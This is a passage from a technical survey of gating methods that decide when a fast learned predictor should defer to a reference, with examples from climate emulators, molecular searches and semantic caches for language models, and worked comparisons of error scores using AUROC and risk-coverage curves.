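In tests on 238 molecular systems, the new method needed a median of 28 reference calls, compared with 254 for the standard search. The earlier Gaussian process version needed only 30, so the trust radius can't account for most of the reduction. The new version was faster and solved 11 systems that the earlier one had failed to solve. But Goswami also changed how the program selects data and controls the model's variance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the radius.

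Four failures came from bad starting structures, some with carbon atoms almost on top of each other. The model learned from the extreme forces in those structures and misdirected the search. A distance score does not prevent this, because it treats a bad training point like any other. With better starting structures, all four searches succeeded.

### Turning off a correction in a climate model

Some similarity gates have no better answer to fall back on when an input is unfamiliar. One group of climate modellers used a detailed simulation with a 3 km grid to train a neural network to correct the temperature, humidity and winds in a global model with a coarse grid of about 200 km. The network sometimes made the climate worse, because its corrections in unfamiliar conditions pushed the simulated atmosphere further from the training data, where its next corrections were even less reliable.

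The group added a one-class support vector machine as a gate. They trained it on 2.8 million columns of air, each described by temperature and humidity at 79 heights. The columns came from a year-long run in which the group kept the coarse model close to the detailed simulation. Training needed no labels and no examples of bad columns. At the chosen threshold, the gate accepted every training column and rejected 2.6% of a separate test set.

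When the gate rejects a column, the program skips the correction and uses the coarse model's own result. The fallback is the model the network was meant to improve, not a more accurate reference. This can still be the right choice under Chow's rule, which only requires the fallback to have a lower expected loss on the rejected inputs.

The table gives errors in year-long simulations, measured against the detailed simulation. The corrected results are averages over four networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

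| Model | Columns rejected | Upper-air temperature (K) | Rain and snow (mm/day) | Water in the column (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse model, no correction | – | 2.48 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Correction, no gate | – | 3.30 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Range box, temperature only | 0.6% | 3.04 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
| Support vector machine, temperature only | 5.0% | 2.84 | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| Support vector machine, temperature and humidity | 20.6% | 1.24 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

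The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of score. Temperature varies so much with the weather that a gate using temperature alone accepted most of the columns that had drifted. Adding humidity raised the rejection rate to about 21% and made the corrected model better than the uncorrected one on all three measures. The gain was largest for the worst of the four networks, whose errors fell by up to 60%, depending on the variable.

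The best threshold depended on the variable. Temperature errors were lowest when the gate rejected about 20% of columns, but the error in water content was lowest at about 60%. The gate also roughly doubled the time per simulation step, because it compared each column with about 16,000 support vectors. This slowdown may be acceptable when the aim is a more accurate climate simulation, but it would cancel much of the benefit in a system built for speed.

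### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores questions with a language model's answers and reuses an answer when a new question looks similar. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026) describes a cache that holds a vector for each question and counts a hit when a stored vector is within a set distance of the new question's vector. The predictor looks up the answer to the nearest stored question, the reference is the language model, and coverage is called the hit rate.

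Published error rates for these caches can be lower than the selective risk. *MVR-cache* (2026), for example, divides wrong hits by all questions, including those the cache did not answer. With a hit rate of 20% and an error rate of 1% by this definition, the selective risk is 5%.

Reusing an answer is safe only if questions with similar vectors have the same answer. *LaCache* (2026) tests a version of this assumption by checking whether 500 pairs of paraphrases are close together and 500 random pairs are far apart. This is an easy test, because two random questions rarely have much in common. A wrong answer is more likely to be reused when two questions have nearly the same wording but different answers.

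*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) reports that business questions about the same figure in two different quarters often have a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction. Yet their correct answers differ sharply. In the system's test, all 146 questions that needed a new answer passed the similarity threshold, so a gate based on similarity alone would have wrongly reused an earlier answer for each of them.

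Raising the similarity threshold doesn't eliminate false matches. *InstCache* (2024) reports a test of GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on real English-language chatbot questions. GPTCache had a hit rate of 22.0% at a threshold of 0.90 and 17.7% at 0.95, but some hits paired questions that needed different answers.

A single threshold also treats all stored questions alike. Suppose one stored question is how to boil an egg, and a reworded version has a similarity of 0.88. Another is about a company's sales in one quarter, and the same question about the next quarter has a similarity of 0.96. A threshold of 0.90 wrongly rejects the first match and wrongly accepts the second. No single threshold gets both right, because the wrong match has the higher similarity. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) attributes to vCache the general finding that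 similarity scores for right and wrong matches overlap heavily and that the best threshold varies widely between stored questions. A single threshold therefore gives either too many errors or too few hits.

*vCache* offers a cache with an error limit that the user sets and a decision rule that it learns during operation. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a reimplementation in which each stored question has its own curve for the probability that its answer is right at similarity $s$:

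$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(s-t)}}.$$

The cache learns $b$ and $t$ for each entry by sometimes calling the language model and checking whether the new answer matches the stored one. A new entry has no checks yet, so the cache always calls the model for it. The cache can also keep errors within the limit by calling the model at random. If a stored answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the limit is 1%, the cache can reuse it one time in ten. The reimplementation added a safety margin for uncertainty about the curve. Without the margin, the hit rate rose to about 85%, but accuracy fell below that of the language model alone.

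The error limit applies only to the cache's disagreement with the language model. In the same tests, 62% to 92% of the reimplemented cache's hits were wrong when checked against the true answers. The language model was right only 8% to 38% of the time, and the cache repeated its mistakes.

Other designs use more information than a single similarity score. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) varies the threshold by type of content, and *MVR-cache* splits a question into segments and compares several vectors. A second language model can judge whether two questions are interchangeable, but running this check before answering adds a model call to many requests. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* proposes running it in the background. Its evaluation assumed a perfect judge, so the gains with a real one could be smaller.

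In business data, fixed rules can do the checking. The system in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* uses similarity only as a first filter, then checks details such as the region, time period and type of question. These checks took about 20 milliseconds. A hit took 408 milliseconds on average, and a full answer took 3,420. Seven paraphrases fell below the similarity threshold and went through the full system, which took longer but caused no errors.

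## Gating on the predicted error: selective prediction

Semantic caches return wrong answers when two questions look alike but need different answers, because a similarity score doesn't measure how quickly the answer changes as the input changes. Selective prediction is more direct because the gate accepts an answer only if its estimated error is low enough.

Chow's rule supports gating on the predicted error because it uses the predictor's expected loss rather than the distance from the training data. Distance matters only through its effect on the expected loss, and that effect varies between inputs. Suppose two inputs each lie 0.1 from their nearest training example, so a similarity gate gives them the same score, and the predictor repeats that example's answer. If the true answer changes by 1 per unit of distance around the first input and by 50 around the second, the errors are 0.1 and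 5.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, put the point in general terms. The best possible score for separating novel inputs from familiar ones is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)},$$

which compares how common the input is in the two kinds of data. The best score for selective prediction is the predictor's expected loss on $x$. If a hospital decides that a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected losses change, and so should the gate's decisions. The ratio stays the same.

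The team also built a small example with one input variable and a known true answer everywhere. One region had noisy answers, another had few training examples, and in a third the true answer oscillated quickly. A gate that minimized the loss on accepted inputs rejected the noisy region, while a novelty test rejected the region with few examples.

In practice nobody knows the expected loss, so the gate has to estimate it with a score. This estimate can fail far from the training data, as it did in Goswami's test of a frequently retuned Gaussian process. How well selective prediction works therefore depends on the score.

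### Four error scores

A classifier usually outputs a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for each class $y$. The cheapest scores use these probabilities directly. One is the probability that the top class is wrong, and another is the margin between the two highest probabilities, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$:

$$s_{\text{top}}(x) = 1-\max_y p(y\mid x), \qquad m(x) = p_{(1)}(x)-p_{(2)}(x).$$

A low $s_{\text{top}}$ or a large margin suggests a safe answer. Suppose a network assigns three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on one input, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 on another. Both inputs have an $s_{\text{top}}$ of 0.50, but the margins are 0.01 and 0.25. If the probabilities are accurate and all mistakes are equally bad, $s_{\text{top}}$ is the right score, because both answers have a 50% chance of being wrong. The margin shows how easily a small change in the network could change the answer. Both scores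 take almost no extra computation, but they depend on the network's probabilities, and a network can assign 0.99 to the wrong class.

Ensemble disagreement works for numerical predictions as well. The developers train $K$ models on different samples of the data or from different random starting points, and the gate measures their spread around the average prediction $\bar f$:

$$s_{\text{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f_k(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2.$$

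This takes about $K$ times as much computation as a single model and misses any error that the models share. If three models predict 9, 10 and 11, the disagreement is 2/3 whether the true answer is 10 or 14. Paplhám's team cites a test by Jiménez and others in which similar methods captured only part of the variation between trained models and none of their shared bias.

A second model can learn to predict the first one's error. The developers run the predictor on inputs with known reference answers, record the losses, and train an error model $e$ to minimize

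$$\sum_i \left(e(x_i)-\ell(f(x_i),r(x_i))\right)^2.$$

With enough data and a flexible model, $e(x)$ approximates the average loss at $x$, the quantity in Chow's rule. The error model can learn to predict mistakes that every member of an ensemble would make. It should be trained on inputs that the predictor hasn't trained on, because the predictor's errors on its own training data are often unusually small. Measuring the errors on these inputs takes reference calls, and the error model may extrapolate as badly as the predictor.

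The fourth score compares two ways of computing the same forecast. A single two-hour forecast should match two one-hour forecasts run in sequence, with the second starting from the first one's result. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. This check needs no labelled errors or second model, but it can't detect an error that both results share.

### Compound parameterization

Weather and climate modellers used learned error scores well before deep learning became common. Their models contain routines called parameterizations, which approximate processes such as radiation and cloud formation. In the US National Center for Atmospheric Research's climate model, these routines took about 70% of the computing time.

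In *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes*, Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues (2008) trained a neural network to emulate the model's routine for sunlight. The network took more than 200 inputs describing a column of air and the sunlight reaching it, and produced about 50 outputs, including heating rates at different heights. It ran about 20 times faster than the original routine and was usually very accurate, but it sometimes made large errors on conditions that were rare in the training data. The team couldn't build a training set that covered every combination of the hundreds of input variables.

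Their solution, which they called a compound parameterization, had three parts: the original routine, the emulator and a quality-control block. The quality-control block contained a second network that took the same inputs as the emulator and predicted a single number, the emulator's root-mean-square error over all $L$ heights in the column:

$$e(x) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(r_j(x)-f_j(x)\right)^2}.$$

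At each grid point and time step, the program ran the error network first. If the predicted error was at most 0.5 kelvin per day, it used the emulator. Otherwise, it ran the original routine. The threshold was roughly the mean error plus two standard deviations. The team chose it by running 50-year simulations with different values and looking for one that stopped errors from accumulating without slowing the model down.

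On more than 100,000 test columns, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.87. The gate rejected less than 1% of the emulator's outputs, with these results:

| Error in heating rate (K/day) | Emulator alone | Compound parameterization |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square, all heights | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Root-mean-square, lowest level | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Most negative error | −46.1 | −9.2 |
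| Most positive error | 13.6 | 9.5 |

The typical error changed little, but the worst errors became much smaller. Reducing the worst errors was the aim, because a single very large error can disturb the rest of a simulation.

In a 50-year simulation, the gate usually deferred 0.05% to 0.1% of grid points per time step, and never more than about 0.6%. At a deferral rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a speed-up of 19.6 instead of 20, before counting the error network. When the model ran without the gate, the emulator's average error doubled from about 0.07 to 0.14 K/day between years 24 and 25. The error network also predicted larger errors at that time, and the increase disappeared with the gate on.

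Krasnopolsky and colleagues accept that a network could in principle correct the emulator's errors instead of only predicting them, but they consider this hardly possible in practice. It would require investigating the poorly covered regions of a space with hundreds of dimensions. Flagging an error is also easier than correcting it, because the error network predicts only one number, whereas a correction needs the size and direction of the error at every height. The team adds that some of the apparent errors may come from sudden jumps in the original routine, where the emulator's smoother answer could be more realistic.

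The correlation of 0.87 is an average over test data from the same climate model. It doesn't show how well the error network does on conditions unlike any in its training data, where the emulator is most likely to fail.

For ocean waves, the group instead based the gate on an inverse network. The exact calculation of how waves exchange energy takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as the rest of the wave model combined. One network emulated this calculation, and the inverse network tried to reconstruct the inputs from the emulator's outputs. If the reconstruction differed too much from the real inputs, the program ran the exact calculation. Without the gate, the emulator's errors accumulated and the simulated waves failed to grow over 24 hours. With it, they grew realistically, and stricter thresholds brought the result closer to the exact one. This was a simple test with the same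 wind everywhere, and the group trained the networks on only about 5,000 examples.

Korean weather modellers later tested two compound schemes, and newer work replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network to calculate the effects of rising and sinking air in the ICON climate model. Extra outputs of the same network predict its own errors. The program averages these predictions, finds the result's percentile $q$ among validation examples, and gives the network's answer a weight of

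$$\lambda = 1-\frac{q-p_0}{p_1-p_0},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The conventional routine gets the remaining weight. With $p_0 = 20$ and $p_1 = 60$, an input at the 30th percentile gets 75% of its answer from the network. The conventional routine runs alongside the network, so the aim is a better climate simulation rather than a faster one. Several mixed versions had better rainfall statistics than the conventional routine alone.

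The mixed model remained stable for 20 years, but so did the network without mixing. The team had trained both with added input noise, so we can't attribute the stability to mixing alone. They also concede that a separate novelty test, like the one-class support vector machine described earlier, might be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, though predicting the error is easier to implement.

In *Machine learning based radiative parameterization scheme and its performance*, Jing, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used an emulator to make radiation calculations about eight times faster in China's global forecasting system, with comparable accuracy over a two-month test. They still list long-term stability as one of two fundamental bottlenecks for such systems.

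### Ranking and calibration

An error score can be good in two ways. It ranks well if it is higher for inputs the predictor gets wrong than for those it gets right. If the score is a probability of error, it is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency of errors, so that about 20% of the answers with a score of 0.2 are wrong.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the fraction of errors a gate catches at each rate of false alarms. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. For numerical predictions, the evaluator first has to decide how large an error counts as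 wrong.

Here are three scores for the same six inputs, each meant as a probability of error:

| Input | Predictor's answer | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | right | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 4 | right | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| **AUROC** | | **0.50** | **0.67** | **1.00** |

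Score A is calibrated, because half the answers are wrong, but it can't separate good inputs from bad ones. Score B is also calibrated: one of the three inputs at 0.33 is wrong, and so are two of the three at 0.67. Of the nine possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, score B ranks the wrong answer higher in four, lower in one, and the same in four, so its AUROC is (4 + 2)/9, or 0.67. Score C badly underestimates the risk but ranks the inputs perfectly.

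If the gate can defer only three of the six inputs, score C is the best choice, because all three answers the gate accepts are right. One of the three is wrong with score B, and an average of 1.5 are wrong with score A, which leaves the gate to choose at random. But if the gate uses the 6% threshold from the earlier example, it accepts all six answers under score C, including the three wrong ones, because no value of score C exceeds 6%.

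The scores only need to rank inputs well if the number of reference calls is capped, but they must also be calibrated if the threshold is calculated by weighing errors against calls. Calibration is usually easier to fix than ranking. Developers can use labelled data to convert the scores into realistic probabilities or to choose the threshold directly, in some cases with a guarantee on the error rate. A conversion that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change AUROC, and improving a poor ranking takes new information about the inputs.

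*Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning* (Howard, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that emulates a program for calculating what a weather satellite should observe. The network also predicts the standard deviation of its own error. The predicted and actual values matched closely for small errors. The network underestimated larger errors, but higher predictions still generally went with higher actual errors. A gate could therefore use the predicted error to decide when to run the original program, as long as its designer doesn't take the predicted values literally. The test was fairly easy, because the team chose the test scans at random from the same month as the training scans.

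### One long step against two short ones

Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, turned the comparison of two routes into a gate for physical simulations. Their predictor $f(s,T)$ takes the current state $s$ and predicts the state after $T$ time steps in a single calculation. They trained it on horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, so it can also predict half of any horizon from 2 upwards. The score is the difference between one long prediction and two chained short ones:

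$$\hat e(s,T) = \left\lVert f(s,T)-f\!\left(f(s,T/2),\,T/2\right)\right\rVert.$$

The score has to be small where the predictor is accurate and the physics is smooth. Suppose each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the true dynamics increase any difference between two states by a factor of at most $L$ over half the horizon. The long prediction is then off by at most $\varepsilon$. On the other route, the first half adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$, which can grow to $L\varepsilon$, and the second half adds up to $\varepsilon$ more. The two results can therefore differ by at most

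$$\hat e(s,T) \le (2+L)\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 3$, the limit is 0.5. A higher score means one of the assumptions has failed, perhaps because the state contains a shock wave or a collision.

A low score doesn't prove that the prediction is accurate. Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only to make the two routes agree, without showing them any correct answers. The networks learned to return the input unchanged. The disagreement fell by about six orders of magnitude, but the error against the real simulation didn't improve.

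The developers set the threshold at a chosen quantile of the scores on a validation set. With 200 validation examples and a quantile of 0.75, the threshold is about the 150th-lowest score. They don't need to know the true errors to set it. When a score exceeds the threshold, the program runs the reference solver for the whole trajectory. This happens for about 25% of new inputs if they resemble the validation set, but the threshold doesn't limit the error.

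The authors tested the method on three systems:

- **A chemical reaction.** Two concentrations vary over a 256 × 256 grid, with sharp reaction fronts moving through it.
- **A compressible gas.** Four quantities describe the gas on a 128 × 128 grid, where shock waves can form.
- **A bouncing ball.** Nine numbers give the position, velocity and spin of a ball inside a cube.

The evaluation covered six horizons and three test sets for each system: one like the training data, one with moderately different physical conditions and one with very different conditions. This gave 54 combinations. For each combination, AUROC measured how well the score separated the quarter of trajectories with the largest errors from the rest. AUROC was better than chance in 53 combinations, with a median of 0.76.

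The exception was the ball at a horizon of 16 steps, with gravity and bounciness far from their training values. The AUROC there was 0.44. Lakshmanan and Chopra explain that the errors came mostly from miscounted wall collisions, which don't depend on whether the predictor takes one step or two. If both routes miss the same bounce, they can agree on the wrong position.

At a horizon of 64 steps, deferring a quarter of the ordinary test trajectories reduced the average error by 43% to 52%. The reference is treated as exact, so deferring a random quarter would have reduced the error by 25%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from using the score to choose which trajectories to defer. The predictor alone was 72 times faster than the solver for the chemical reaction and 26 times faster for the gas. With deferral, the speed-up was about 3, close to the limit of 4 for a 25% deferral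 rate. For single trajectories of the ball, the solver was so fast that the predictor saved no time.

Even in the cell with an AUROC of 0.44, deferral reduced the average error by 36%, which is better than random. AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs and ignores how large the errors are, so a score can order most pairs wrongly and still catch a few very large errors.

The main results came from one training run per system. Each predictor was then trained three times and the results were averaged. Again, only one of the 54 cells was below chance, but this time it was the ball at 32 steps, with an AUROC of 0.43. The cell that originally failed, at 16 steps, averaged 0.59. The paper presents the 0.43 as confirmation of the original failure, although it belongs to a different horizon.

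The repeated runs also weaken the claim that this score is better than the alternatives. The table gives the average AUROC on ordinary test data at horizons of 16, 32 and 64 steps, calculated from the published results.

| Score | Chemical reaction | Gas | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long step against two short ones, main run | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Learned error model | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
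| One long step against two short ones, average of three runs | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

In the main run, nearly all of the advantage comes from the gas. Over three runs, the gas result falls below both alternatives, while the ball result improves. The alternatives were not repeated in the same way, so the order of the three methods is uncertain. Comparing two routes has the practical advantage of needing only one trained network and no labelled errors.

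### Deferring when more data would help

In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) propose a gate that responds only to epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce. It uses the expected regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible predictor for the same inputs.

Let $D$ be the training data and $\theta$ the unknown parameters of the process that produced it. The learned prediction is $H(x,D)$, and the best prediction for someone who knew $\theta$ would be $h(x,\theta)$. The expected regret is

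$$E(x,D) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ell(H(x,D),y)-\ell(h(x,\theta),y)\right],$$

where the average covers all values of $\theta$ that are plausible given the data, and the answers $y$ that they predict. The gate rejects $x$ when $E(x,D)$ exceeds a rejection cost $\delta$. Franc and Paplham prove that this rule minimizes the average of regret on accepted inputs and rejection costs on the others.

The total expected loss $T$ is the sum of the regret $E$ and the unavoidable loss $A$. For ordinary classification errors, the formulas are

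$$T = 1-\max_y p(y\mid x,D), \qquad E = \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\max_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\right]-\max_y p(y\mid x,D).$$

Suppose two equally plausible models read two scans. Both give the first a 60% probability of disease. For the second, one gives 90% and the other 30%, which also averages to 60%. The total expected loss is therefore 0.4 for both scans, and a gate that uses the top-class probability treats them the same. The regret is 0 for the first scan but (0.9 + 0.7)/2 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the second, because more data could show which model is right.

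For squared error, the regret equals the variance of the plausible models' predictions. This is a theoretical justification for using ensemble disagreement, provided the ensemble's members represent the plausible models well.

The regret also partly joins selective prediction with similarity gating. Franc and Paplham illustrate this with a straight line fitted to ten noisy points, most of them near $x = 0$. The regret is

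$$E(x) = v_b x^2 + 2c_{ab}x + v_a,$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the variances of the estimated intercept and slope, and $c_{ab}$ is their covariance. A small error in the slope matters little near the data but causes larger and larger errors further away. The regret therefore grows with distance, as a similarity score would, but its units are those of the loss. At $x = 0$, the variance of the noise is 2.66. A gate that rejects total losses above 2 would reject this input, although it lies in the middle of the data. The regret there is only about 0.3, so a gate that rejects regrets above 1 would accept it. These calculations assume that the true relation is a straight line. If it curves outside the range of the data, the regret will be too low.

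Whether to defer on regret or on total loss depends on the reference. Chow's rule defers when $T > c + L_R$, where $c$ is the penalty for calling the reference and $L_R$ is the reference's expected loss. If the reference gives the best possible answer from the same input, its loss is $A$, and the rule becomes $E > c$. If it uses extra information to always find the true answer, its loss is 0, and the rule becomes $T > c$. A radiologist looking at the same unclear scan is closer to the first case, and a biopsy is closer to the second.

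Franc and Paplham tested their gate only on simulated data, with curves described by cubic polynomials. Over 3,000 trials, their gate had the lowest regret on accepted inputs at every training set size. With small training sets, a gate based on total loss did nearly as well, because most of the loss came from the lack of data.

Paplhám's team later compared 14 ways of estimating uncertainty on images with repeated human labels. In one collection, about 50 people had classified each of 10,000 photographs, so the team could estimate how ambiguous each image was. The team ranked the methods twice, by how well they reduced total loss and by how well they reduced regret. The two rankings were nearly the same (correlation 0.96), because images with a high total loss usually had a high regret too.

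The choice mattered more on a few other data sets. For one collection of tree images, the correlation was only 0.25 when the networks were trained on the full range of human labels. The team also proved that the gate that best limits total loss and regret together uses a weighted sum of $A$ and $E$. But current methods estimate the two parts poorly. On the two data sets where the parts differed most clearly, the best weighted sum of a method's estimates typically came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal result than its best single estimate.

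## Comparing the two kinds of gate on the same budget

A fair comparison of a similarity gate with an error gate uses the same predictor for both and lets them defer the same share of inputs. Otherwise one gate may look better only because it calls the reference more often or works with a more accurate predictor.

Keeping the predictor the same can be hard because some ways of scoring errors also change the predictor. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared more than ten scores for image classifiers. One of them, ConfidNet, adds a network that estimates how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. Another averages the classifier's outputs over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but averaging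 also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the mean error rate on accepted images across all levels of coverage was 6.7% with averaging and 7.3% with ConfidNet. When a score can't be separated from its predictor, we have to compare whole systems.

The budget should also include the compute used to calculate the score, such as for the extra networks in an ensemble. It should include the reference answers used to train an error model too, because they could have been used to train the predictor instead.

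Random deferral and perfect ordering are the baselines for judging a gate. Random deferral leaves the selective risk equal to the predictor's overall error rate at every coverage, so a score that does no better isn't worth computing. Perfect ordering gives the best possible result because it uses the true errors to defer the worst answers first. If the predictor is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, perfect ordering accepts no errors up to a coverage of $a$. At a higher coverage $c$, its selective risk is $1 - a/c$.

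Weather modellers have a third baseline, which is to save time without an emulator by running the original radiation routine at fewer time steps. *Impact of Horizontal Resolution on the Robustness of Radiation Emulators* (2023) uses this as a benchmark for an emulator with the same computing speed. A system with a gate isn't worth building if it does worse than this baseline, however well the gate's score ranks the inputs.

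### A risk-coverage curve for ten inputs

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. To draw it, sort the test inputs from the safest score to the riskiest, accept them one at a time, and calculate the error rate among those accepted so far. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average of these error rates. For $n$ inputs,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ safest inputs}}{k}.$$

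Lower is better. Here are ten inputs on which a distance score and an error score disagree:

| Input | Distance | Predicted error | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | right |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | right |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 | right |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | right |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.20 | right |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.07 | right |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.15 | right |
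| 10 | 2.5 | 0.03 | wrong |

Inputs 4 and 6 are close to the training data but ambiguous, so only the error score flags them. Input 10 is far from the data, and the predictor is confidently wrong about it, so only the distance score flags it. The resulting selective risks are:

| Coverage | Random deferral | Distance score | Error score | Perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
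| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **AURC, all ten levels** | **0.30** | **0.18** | **0.22** | **0.06** |

The distance score has the smaller area under its curve, but at a coverage of 0.7 or 0.8 the error score lets through half as many errors. The curves cross because the error score ranks input 10 as the second safest. That one mistake gives it a selective risk of 0.5 at a coverage of 0.2, which greatly increases its area but doesn't matter to someone who plans to defer 20% of inputs.

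Other summary measures can reverse the order. The AUROC is 0.67 for distance and 0.71 for predicted error. A newer measure by Traub and others multiplies each risk by its coverage before averaging, which gives less weight to low coverage. For the risks here, it is 0.13 for distance and 0.12 for predicted error. A designer who knows the deferral rate should therefore compare the gates at that rate, and use the area only when the rate has not been set.

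A difference between two gates can also be due to chance. Gates with the same coverage accept many of the same inputs, so they should be compared on the errors that only one of them accepts. Suppose the distance gate accepts seven more errors than the error gate. The difference is probably real if the distance gate alone accepts 7 errors and the error gate alone accepts none, but it could easily be luck if those counts are 30 and 23.

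### Why gates fall short of perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break down the distance between a real gate and the ceiling. Their gap $\Delta(c)$ is the accuracy of perfect ordering at coverage $c$ minus the gate's accuracy on the inputs it accepts. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it equals the AURC minus the AURC of perfect ordering, which is 0.12 for the distance score in the example and 0.16 for the error score. They bound the gap measured on a test set by five terms:

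$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is noise in the answers. It is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the predictor's own weakness, meaning how far it falls short of that best classifier.
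- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. This is the only term that depends purely on the order of the scores.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ comes from the limited size of the test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ covers practical problems such as incomplete training, tied scores, a badly placed threshold and a change in the inputs after training.

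A small example shows how much of a gate's accuracy gap comes from poor ranking. Suppose the predictor has a 90% chance of being right on each of two inputs and a 60% chance on each of two others. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so a gate that ranked every correct answer first would reach 100% at a coverage of one half. A gate that accepts one input of each kind reaches 75%, a gap of 0.25. Accepting the two 90% inputs instead would recover 0.15 of that gap, which is the ranking loss. No gate that uses only the inputs can recover the other 0.10. A better predictor might, unless the answers are random.

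The terms are more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, since a larger model often improves both the predictions and the ranking. Their printed formula for $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is also faulty. With two classes, it is zero whenever the predictor chooses class 1, even if that choice is certainly wrong. If class 1 has a probability of 10% on every input and the predictor always chooses it, the gap at 10% coverage is 0.9, but the formulas for noise, approximation and ranking add up to only 0.1.

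Their experiments still support the general picture. On an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes, the gap grew when the crescents overlapped more and when the model was too simple to draw a curved boundary. More capable networks also came closer to perfect ordering on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. To study noise in real images, they used image collections labelled by several people and found that accuracy at the same coverage was lower on the images the labellers disagreed about most.

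They then compared four scores on CIFAR-100 with three network sizes and averaged the results over five training runs. The baseline was the softmax score, the network's highest class probability. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, greatly improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, reduced the gap slightly. An ensemble of five networks reduced it most.

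Temperature scaling has little effect on the gap because it rarely changes the order of the inputs, and can do so only when there are three or more classes. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, two inputs have top probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. For example, histogram binning gives all scores in a range the same value, so the gate can only select among those inputs at random.

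The pair also propose a test for whether the ranking can improve. If a learned error model predicts mistakes better than the predictor's own confidence does, the confidence score omits useful information. An error model is therefore worth trying even if the final system won't include it.

The gap widened in every setting when the inputs changed. It grew as Rabanser and Papernot added stronger noise, blur and other damage to CIFAR-10 images, and also on tissue images from a hospital that hadn't supplied training data. The networks became confidently wrong on these inputs. The researchers recommend pairing selective prediction with a check for such changes, which is one use for a similarity score.

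### Two fallback rules over Korea

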